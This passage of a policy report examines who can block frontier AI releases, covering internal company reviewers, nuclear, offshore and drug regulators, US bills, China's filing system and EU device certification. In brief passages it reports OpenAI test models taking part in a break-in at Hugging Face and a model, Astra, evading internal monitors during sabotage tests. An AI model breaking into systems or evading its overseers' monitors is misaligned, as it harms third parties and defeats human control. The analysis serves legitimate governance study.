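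OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. The California terms do not require OpenAI to report when the committee halts a release or executives resist, although officials could ask at the quarterly meetings.

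The committee is also not fully independent. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to put in place a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one by September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit owns OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion, so a halt that hurt the company would also shrink the nonprofit's endowment.

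### Anthropic and its Trust

Until early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the safety policy, made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They then informed the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who knows the models well but also has a large stake in the company.

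The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust each have a veto when Anthropic justifies a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other companies' models already create, because both must then approve the report. GovAI presents this as a special case, so an ordinary launch does not appear to need their consent.

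The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and would eventually elect a majority of its board, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 forum post. They choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't replace them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can still change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

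Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions, so outsiders can read its reasons for going ahead. An outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. If the Trust rejected a draft and accepted a revised one, the published version might not show this.

### Google DeepMind's launch forum

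Google DeepMind has the plainest rule. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff write a safety case, and general release requires "the appropriate corporate governance body" to review and approve it (Google DeepMind, 2025). If that body does nothing, the launch is delayed. Later that year, the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

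Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). The forum works alongside an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The directors therefore seem to provide general oversight and leave decisions on individual launches to the forum.

It is harder to find out who appoints the forum's members or which executive could overrule them. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, but a newsletter analysis, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section "thin" and found limited accountability to anyone outside the company. The public would probably learn of a refusal only from a leak.

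### Delays and bypasses on record

The best evidence that an internal veto can work is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said his committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which published extracts from his testimony, called this encouraging but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee used its power. The committee may have stopped something dangerous or only asked for another week of tests.

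OpenAI's earlier Deployment Safety Board had less success. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a version of GPT-4 with users in India before the board had approved it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the same trial that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A company's internal review board has little control over a business partner that already has the model.

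The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved OpenAI models that were still being tested. According to Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

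OpenAI has assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee the investigation, but it hasn't disclosed whether anybody told the committee about the earlier warnings. The important decisions were about whether to keep an experiment running, and part-time directors can't halt an experiment they don't know about.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

Astra, a more capable model that had no part in the break-in, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. The company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that rating. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also held back some larger training runs and restarted the main one on 28 August.

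On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the new safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations and was due to give paying subscribers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

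OpenAI had in effect postponed its decision for a few weeks and then accepted the case with conditions. Pausing the training of a leading model is expensive, so this is good evidence that a developer will sometimes restrain itself. It is weaker evidence that the internal reviewers can restrain it, because it is unclear from either announcement who made the decision. Altman may have decided alone, or the advisory group or Kolter's committee may have insisted on it.

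The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also found that OpenAI had not said who was responsible for the August slowdown. It reported that the company broke up its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among specialists in other teams. OpenAI disputes this account.

The reviewers also had no finished standard to apply. The 2025 framework didn't specify safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI promised an update on 18 August, but Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards and had still not published the update when it rated Astra Critical. Whoever approved the release therefore had to decide what safeguards were sufficient while already reviewing Astra.

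OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model in ordinary tests. A cautious reviewer could reasonably have decided against release, but the public doesn't know whether any reviewer tried to stop it.

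By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports in October 2026. Robinson's departure suggests that someone close to the evidence had lost confidence in the company, but it doesn't show that OpenAI overruled him on Astra or any other model.

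### The nuclear safety committee

British nuclear operators must have an internal reviewer by law. Condition 13 of every UK nuclear site licence requires the operator to appoint a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the operator's operations. A meeting is valid only if at least five members attend, including an independent one.

A British nuclear operator chooses the members of its nuclear safety committee, but the public regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, approves the committee's terms of reference and can object to any appointment. The regulator can also specify matters that the operator must refer to the committee, so managers can't avoid awkward advice by not asking for it.

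Unlike Kolter's committee, this one has no veto. But the operator must send the regulator a full record of the committee's discussion and advice within 14 days of each meeting. If the operator intends to reject any of that advice, it must notify the regulator as soon as practicable and give its reasons. Urgent proposals may follow a faster process that the regulator has approved in advance.

If the same rules applied to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Altman could still overrule it, but he would have to explain why to a public official. The routine meeting records matter as much as the notice, because if a company had to report only its disagreements, managers could press reviewers to soften their advice before anyone wrote it down.

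The nuclear model has limits. One independent member out of seven is easy to outvote, and the operator still pays for the committee. The notice has force because the regulator can act on it, so a similar letter to an agency with no authority over AI developers would achieve less.

### Access and speed against pay and loyalty

Insiders can run new experiments on the model itself, which is what outside critics find hardest to do. If a safety case includes a claim that the model cannot do something, an internal reviewer can ask a colleague to retest the claim with better tools that afternoon.

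Internal bodies can also act quickly. OpenAI paused about a day after a worrying result, and the pause covered internal work, which most outside reviewers can't reach. An internal body can also intervene during training. Speed and access are the best argument for internal review, which no outside arrangement is likely to replace entirely.

Reviewers who work for the company have a financial stake in its success, since AI companies pay staff partly in shares. Suppose an adviser owns $5 million of stock, and recommending a three-month delay would lower the share price by 2%. The recommendation would cost the adviser $100,000. An honest adviser might still recommend the delay, but over many close decisions the money would probably make some difference.

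Directors also face pressure from staff and investors. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Staff and investors revolted, and he returned within days. Director Natasha McCauley resigned after his return, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial coverage. The dispute was about trust in Altman, not a safety case, but it showed that a board with legal authority may still be unable to enforce its decisions when the people who run and fund the company oppose them. Directors considering whether to block a major release will presumably remember this.

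Competition affects even reviewers who don't care about money. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that withholds its own may lose its position and protect hardly anyone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for this. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic requires the approval of its board and Trust.

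The reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail over a series. Suppose existing models carry a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and each new one adds 0.1 percentage points. Each addition looks minor beside the existing risk, but ten releases double the total to 2% without any board having voted to accept a doubling. An internal reviewer can see this happening but can refuse only its own company's contribution.

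### Making internal refusals stick

One remedy is to change whom the reviewers answer to. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee, rather than the chief executive, could appoint and remove members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the committee could have its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". If the nonprofit's chair sees its role that way, the committee may make little use of its formal powers.

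Outside members would help too, particularly if the company couldn't dismiss them. The independent board committees promised under the White House Accord might provide some. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first. They are to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This could give independent experts nearly an insider's view, but OpenAI still decides what to release.

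Dissenters already have some protection. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel for the same purpose. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. These protections work best when somebody has broken a rule. An adviser who thinks the chief executive has made a lawful but reckless judgement has less to report, and overruling the adviser does not breach OpenAI's framework.

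A rule modelled on nuclear regulation, requiring the company to notify officials when its chief executive disagrees with its reviewers, would cover that situation with little burden. The company would still make the decision and could act without waiting for a reply. Developers might object that the notice would expose trade secrets or security flaws, but it could be confidential, as the voluntary government reviews already are. Reviewers might also become more guarded if they knew that officials would read their advice. That is a real drawback, though probably a smaller one than leaving the chief executive free to ignore them in private.

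The notice would need to go to someone who can act on it. The European Commission already has the powers to investigate such a notice. California's attorney general could take OpenAI to court if the notice showed that the company had breached its 2025 agreement with the attorney general, but there is no such agreement with Anthropic or Google.

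## Should a public authority decide, by approving each model or licensing each developer?

Governments usually control dangerous activities through prior approval or licensing. Under prior approval, a public authority examines each product, and nobody may sell or use it until the authority accepts the case for it. Under licensing, the authority examines the company, and nobody may carry on the activity without a licence. For frontier AI, an approving authority would rule on each model's safety case, while a licensing authority would decide who may build such models.

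An authority that approves each model can reject one whose safety case has a serious gap and leave the developer's other models on sale. But it has no say until the developer asks to release a model, which by then may have been in internal use for months. A licensing body can act earlier. It can refuse a company with weak security or too few people who understand the risks, even if that company has never built a dangerous model, and it can attach conditions to training and internal use. Withdrawing a licence, however, would shut down everything the company sells and disrupt every customer who depends on it, so a licensing body with no milder power would seldom do this.

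### Oil platforms

The Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore installation should have a safety case. He also wanted the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to hand over safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive. Since regulations followed in 1992, an operator in British waters has needed the regulator to accept its safety case before running an installation.

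The safety case must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and explain how the operator controls them. By accepting it, the regulator judges that the measures as a whole are likely to comply with the law if the operator carries them out. The operator must then run the installation as the safety case describes, get the regulator's acceptance again before making a material change, and review the whole document at least every five years. A company planning a new production platform must also notify the regulator of the design while changes are still cheap.

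By November 1995 the Health and Safety Executive had accepted a safety case for every existing installation. That total doesn't show whether the regulator approved whatever it received or operators kept improving their safety cases until they passed. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, must give an operator a reasonable chance to revise and resubmit a safety case before finally rejecting it, so a count of final rejections would miss every case that an operator fixed after the regulator sent it back.

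### New drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a clearer record. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Leonard Sacks and colleagues, 2014) covers 302 applications for new kinds of drug between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on first submission. Of the 151 it turned down, it later approved 71, after a median delay of 435 days. It had not approved the other 80, about a quarter of all the applications, by the end of the study.

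Companies had tested these products for years and believed they were ready to sell. Many of the refusals concerned the dose or the benefit rather than the danger, so the figures don't show how many harmful drugs the FDA stopped. They do show that a reviewer with a veto can reject products often without destroying an industry, and that a developer's confidence in its own evidence is a poor guide to how an outsider will judge it.

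The FDA's veto was once weaker. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the agency objected in time. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for better evidence, while the drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the agency's approval before a drug could be sold, so a drug now stays off the market if the agency does not act. Congress also required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA can also halt a trial in people, so its authority begins well before there is a finished product.

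Drug companies have often left important information out of their announcements when the FDA refused to approve a drug. Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' public statements in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (2015). The companies' press releases matched only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this. The FDA kept most such letters confidential until 2025, when it began publishing them in bulk. An AI authority that left developers to announce its refusals could expect similar omissions.

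### A nuclear licence with later consents

British nuclear regulation starts by licensing the company. Nobody may build or run a reactor without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which assesses the applicant's organisation and competence as well as its site and plans. The licence comes with 36 standard conditions, one of which requires the operator to set up the nuclear safety committee that advises it.

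Several other conditions let the ONR divide the work into stages and forbid the operator to start the next one without its consent. The company building Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset, received its site licence in late 2012 but could not pour the concrete base for the first reactor until the ONR consented in late 2018. It will need more consents later, including for restarting a reactor after its periodic shutdown. The ONR can therefore refuse a particular step without taking away the licence.

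Hunterston B, a Scottish power station, is an example. In March 2018 its operator, EDF, shut down one of its two reactors for inspection and found more cracks in the graphite core than it had predicted. The ONR assessed a new safety case and let the reactor restart in August 2020, for about six months of operation. In effect, the ONR postponed its decision for more than two years and then gave a conditional acceptance, and EDF kept its licence throughout.

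A licensed AI developer might similarly need consent before its largest training runs, before its staff use a new model, and before public release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so an authority that approved only public releases would not yet have been asked to approve them.

The comparison has limits, because a reactor takes years to build on a site that inspectors can visit, and it is clear when one has been switched on. A training run takes months or less, in data centres that also do other work, and developers keep modifying the model afterwards. A regulator would need to define each stage precisely and have a way to check that a company had not begun it before getting consent.

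### China's filing system

China already requires prior approval for some AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company files by submitting its own assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there test the model, and the national office makes the final decision.

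A 2024 technical standard specified what to test. The company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of that set and no more than 5% of a matching set of acceptable questions. These requirements are unusually precise, and the 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

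By the end of 2024 the administration had registered 302 services. It publishes the successful filings but not the refusals, so the rejection rate is unknown, though some companies do fail. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, 2024) that his company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers for advice, and passed on the second attempt after months.

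China's experience shows that a government can review models as fast as companies produce them, at least with tests as simple as these. It is weaker evidence that officials can judge a safety case about cyberattacks or loss of control, since the tests deal largely with what a chatbot says, including whether it criticises the state. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The system gives some support to the common fear that a government will use a public veto to control speech.

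### Proposals in Congress

American proposals to review models before release differ most on what happens after a bad result.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Could a bad result stop its release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Energy Department | No |
| Warner's July bill, S. 5061 | National Security Agency | No |
| Warner's September bill | New board in the Commerce Department | Depends on how the board enforces its standards |
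| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Yes, though the company could sue |
| Third Way's plan | CAISI or private assessors | Yes |
| Anthropic's October draft | Assessors whom developers may pay | Only if a federal judge agrees |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2025. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to give the Energy Department whatever it asked for, including code, training data and weights, and the department would test the models with attacks at least as strong as real-world jailbreaks. Deploying a model without taking part would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

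But the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, so a model could do terribly and still go on sale. The bill seems designed to gather evidence for a stronger system later, because the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licensing, within 360 days. It would also have to draw up options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

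Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, took a similar approach in July 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill would make developers give the NSA a working copy of a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and the NSA would then offer guidance for "voluntary vendor actions". The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the government could not require a developer to fix anything, and that the bill provides no way to settle disagreements over test results.

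The bill could still take a model off the market, but only for a breach of procedure. A developer that released a model without giving the NSA access would have seven days' notice to withdraw it and hand over a copy, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. A company that gave access on time and ignored everything the NSA told it would owe nothing. In the terms of the five powers, the bill would turn the right to see a model and criticise it in private from a favour into a duty. (Warner proposed another kind of refusal in the same package. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced a bill that would stop federal agencies from buying AI systems capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The government would refuse as a customer.)

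### The bill that Cruz stopped

Warner's next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would go further by creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to prepare safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Whether the board could refuse a model would depend on the penalty for breaking its standards. If a court could order the company to withdraw the model, the standards would work much like a veto.

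On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily, a reasonable concern given that the bill did not yet have a number.

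Cruz was open to some kinds of veto and had been negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the day of Cruz's objection that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

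### Two plans from outside Congress

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes the simplest rule, which is that every frontier model must be vetted and any model that fails may not be publicly released. Either CAISI or licensed private assessors could do the vetting. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

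Sexton writes that he does not want to give the government a "standing veto", which he thinks it already has. His plan would still create one if CAISI did the vetting. He objects specifically to a veto without published standards, like the one the Commerce Department used on Fable 5. He also criticises the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that relies on private assessors, because it does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

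Anthropic's own draft bill reached the press in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, assessors registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the assessors, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An assessor who found a grave enough risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

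The department could suspend a model only if it showed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under the framework. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and within days Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

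The advocates had a point, because Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which reverses the usual rule for safety cases. Suppose an assessor finds that a developer tested its model so badly that nobody knows whether it can help build a biological weapon. Under the offshore or FDA rules, that is reason enough to refuse. Under the draft, it probably would not be enough, because a gap in the evidence does not show that harm is imminent. The government would need evidence that the model is dangerous, which outsiders find hardest to get.

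Both Anthropic's draft and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft involve federal judges, but they differ on who has to sue. Under the senators' draft, the government could block a model and the company would have to sue to get it released. Under Anthropic's, the government would have to sue first, and the model could stay in use until the government won. If the evidence is too thin to convince a judge either way, the senators' draft favours the government and Anthropic's favours the company.

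A bill from Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress would be rejecting superintelligent systems in advance, so no safety case could get one approved.

### The case for a public veto

Somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and most of the people who would suffer from a bad choice neither work for an AI company nor own shares in one. They can vote out a government, but not an AI company's chief executive. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies argued that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. The coalition also asked for more examination of models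 before companies deploy them internally, which a veto limited to public release would not provide.

Officials also don't stand to lose money if a developer's share price falls. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. This conflict of interest is a strong argument against leaving the decision to the company, but officials may also decide badly, because fear of blame can make them too cautious.

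A public veto can also bind competitors, which no company board can do. If the same authority reviews every developer, none of them gains by releasing a dangerous model first. The authority could also apply the rule to foreign companies that sell in its market, but it could not stop them from releasing models elsewhere. Cruz's worry about a race with China therefore applies to any American veto that Chinese developers do not face. How much that worry should count depends on what the authority refuses. Holding back a model that would make biological weapons easier to build protects Americans from that model even if China eventually builds its own.

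Finally, a public authority can enforce its decisions, though fines alone may not be enough. Tech Times UK put Anthropic's revenue in October 2026 at an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The minimum fine in Warner's July bill is less than 0.1% of that daily figure, and the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum is about 0.6%. Courts could impose more, but a company might reasonably treat a fine near the minimum as a cost of doing business, which it could not do with an order to switch off the model.

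### The danger of political decisions

The most common objection to a public veto is that politicians will misuse it. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, concedes that giving the executive branch this power would let a president interfere, and that future administrations could use it for reasons unrelated to safety. He asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as harshly as they treated Fable 5 after a similar phone call. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because Anthropic rated GPT-5.5 as less capable, but nobody can settle the question while the standard is secret.

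The Fable episode supports arguments on both sides. The government restricted that model without any law designed for the purpose, so declining to create a statutory veto would not have prevented the restriction. A statute could require published criteria and written reasons, and Congress could forbid officials to use export controls as a substitute. Without that prohibition, a new approval law would give the government a second way to stop a model.

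Licensing is more dangerous than product approval in this respect. Refusing one model can cost a company a few months' sales, but an official who can revoke its licence can threaten its existence, and may get concessions without putting the threat in writing. The British nuclear arrangement reduces the danger by letting the regulator refuse smaller steps. It also gives the decisions to a specialist body outside the ministries, and Commerce is not such a body.

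### Immature tests and an unclear product

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the approval system used for drugs would suit frontier AI badly. Under such a system, which they call "approval regulation", the government makes companies run experiments and lets them sell a product only if it is satisfied with the results.

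One of their reasons is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule at a fixed dose, but a developer can retrain a model, attach new tools to it or change its instructions, and another company may build something quite different on top of it. An authority that approved only the original model would miss these changes, and reviewing every change would take up nearly all of its time. The offshore rule partly addresses this by requiring operators to get fresh acceptance only for material changes. Someone would still have to define "material" for AI, and a change that looks trivial to the developer may turn out to matter.

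Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Drug reviewers know roughly what to look for, and a trial measures it in patients like those who will take the drug. A test of an AI model usually measures a stand-in for the harm, such as success at hacking exercises, and people who later misuse the model will try to succeed where the testers failed. The harm may also spread well beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for it.

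Poor tests lead an authority to refuse harmless models as well as approve dangerous ones. In an example with invented figures, 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but also fails 10% of the harmless ones. The authority would refuse 108 models, 99 of them by mistake. If each refusal loses $2 billion in benefits, the total cost is $216 billion. If each dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, the nine correct refusals prevent $900 billion of expected harm, and the test is worth using. If the chance is 1%, they prevent only $90 billion, which is less than the refusals cost. Immature tests are therefore a good argument against a veto over moderate risks, but a much weaker one when the possible harm is enormous.

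Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the difficulties. Their view fits the Hawley–Blumenthal approach of testing first and deciding on licensing later, although that approach leaves the public without a veto in the meantime.

### Slow rules and protected incumbents

Rules can go out of date even when reviewers work quickly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill identifies frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them, which is easy to check but becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get more capability from less computing power. Warner's July bill instead covers any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, and has a board of officials and outside experts decide what counts. That definition can keep up with the technology, but a developer may not know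 whether the law applies to its model until the board decides. Sexton cites the FDA as an example of what can go wrong, since it took until June 2026 to approve a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years.

Critics also expect a veto to protect the largest companies from competition. Preparing a safety case costs little compared with training a frontier model, so approval alone should not keep out many competitors that could otherwise afford to enter. Licensing could restrict competition more if the licensing body requires a record of safe operation, since only companies already in the business can supply one.

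Incumbents may gain more by helping to write the rules. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill. That is thin evidence on its own, but Anthropic's October draft shows that the company was proposing the terms on which the government could stop its models. Such a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version it finds acceptable.

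### Disclosure and liability instead

Some people would rather have no prior veto, and would instead make developers publish what they know about the risks and pay for any harm they cause. Ryan Greenblatt's proposal for risk reports, for example, relies on disclosure and outside criticism. Disclosure costs little and lets officials learn about the technology before they regulate it, and a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. But it reduces risk only if somebody responds to it, and a developer under competitive pressure may publish an alarming report and release the model anyway.

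Liability gives the developer a reason to react. Interest in it grew in the autumn of 2026, when Hawley said he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when the company knows much more about the risk than a regulator could, because the company can then choose the right precautions. Liability also saves effort, since courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would have trouble identifying who was responsible.

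Some features of frontier AI favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know more than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability. But a company can pay no more than it is worth, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no functioning court in which to sue. Victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used.

Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way around the first problem. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Suppose a release has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $5 billion, and a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. Damages of $25 billion for the smaller accident would give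 the developer an expected liability of $5 billion before release, and a $100 billion company could pay them. If the chance of a revealing accident were only 1%, the damages would have to be $500 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil's remedy therefore works best for dangers that give some warning, and would do much less to deter a release whose first serious accident might be the catastrophe.

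## How do notified bodies judge medical devices, and when do they refuse?

A law can require prior approval without having government officials do the review. In the European Union, nobody may sell a hip replacement or a pacemaker until a notified body has certified it. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. Europe has used this system for more than thirty years, and its record includes refusals, delays and one notorious fraud.

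### An implant's path to the market

The current rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It sorts devices into classes by risk. Manufacturers themselves certify most of the simplest products, such as ordinary bandages. Hip replacements, breast implants and pacemakers are in class III, the highest, and get the fullest review.

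Suppose a company has designed a new hip replacement. It applies to a notified body that has permission to assess that type of device. The body checks that the application is complete and that it has suitable staff, then signs a contract with the company.

The body then examines the company and the product. Auditors visit the factory, and sometimes its suppliers, to see how the company designs, makes and monitors its implants. Other reviewers read the technical documentation, which covers the implant's design and materials, the hazards the company identified, how it addressed each one, and the test results. This file serves much the same purpose as a safety case, because it must show that the implant meets the regulation's safety requirements and that its benefits justify the remaining risks. The company must usually also run a trial in patients, though it may not need to if, for example,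 the implant is a modest change to a model it already sells.

For most new class III implants, the notified body must send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an EU panel of independent experts. The panel has 21 days to decide whether the device needs an opinion, based mainly on how novel it is and whether similar devices have been causing problems. If it does, the panel has 60 days in total to deliver the opinion. The notified body may disagree with the panel but must give its reasons, which the European Commission publishes with the opinion. Of the five powers, the panel therefore has the power to object publicly, while the notified body keeps the veto.

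If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years. It can limit which patients may receive the implant or demand further studies after launch. It must audit the company at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if something goes wrong.

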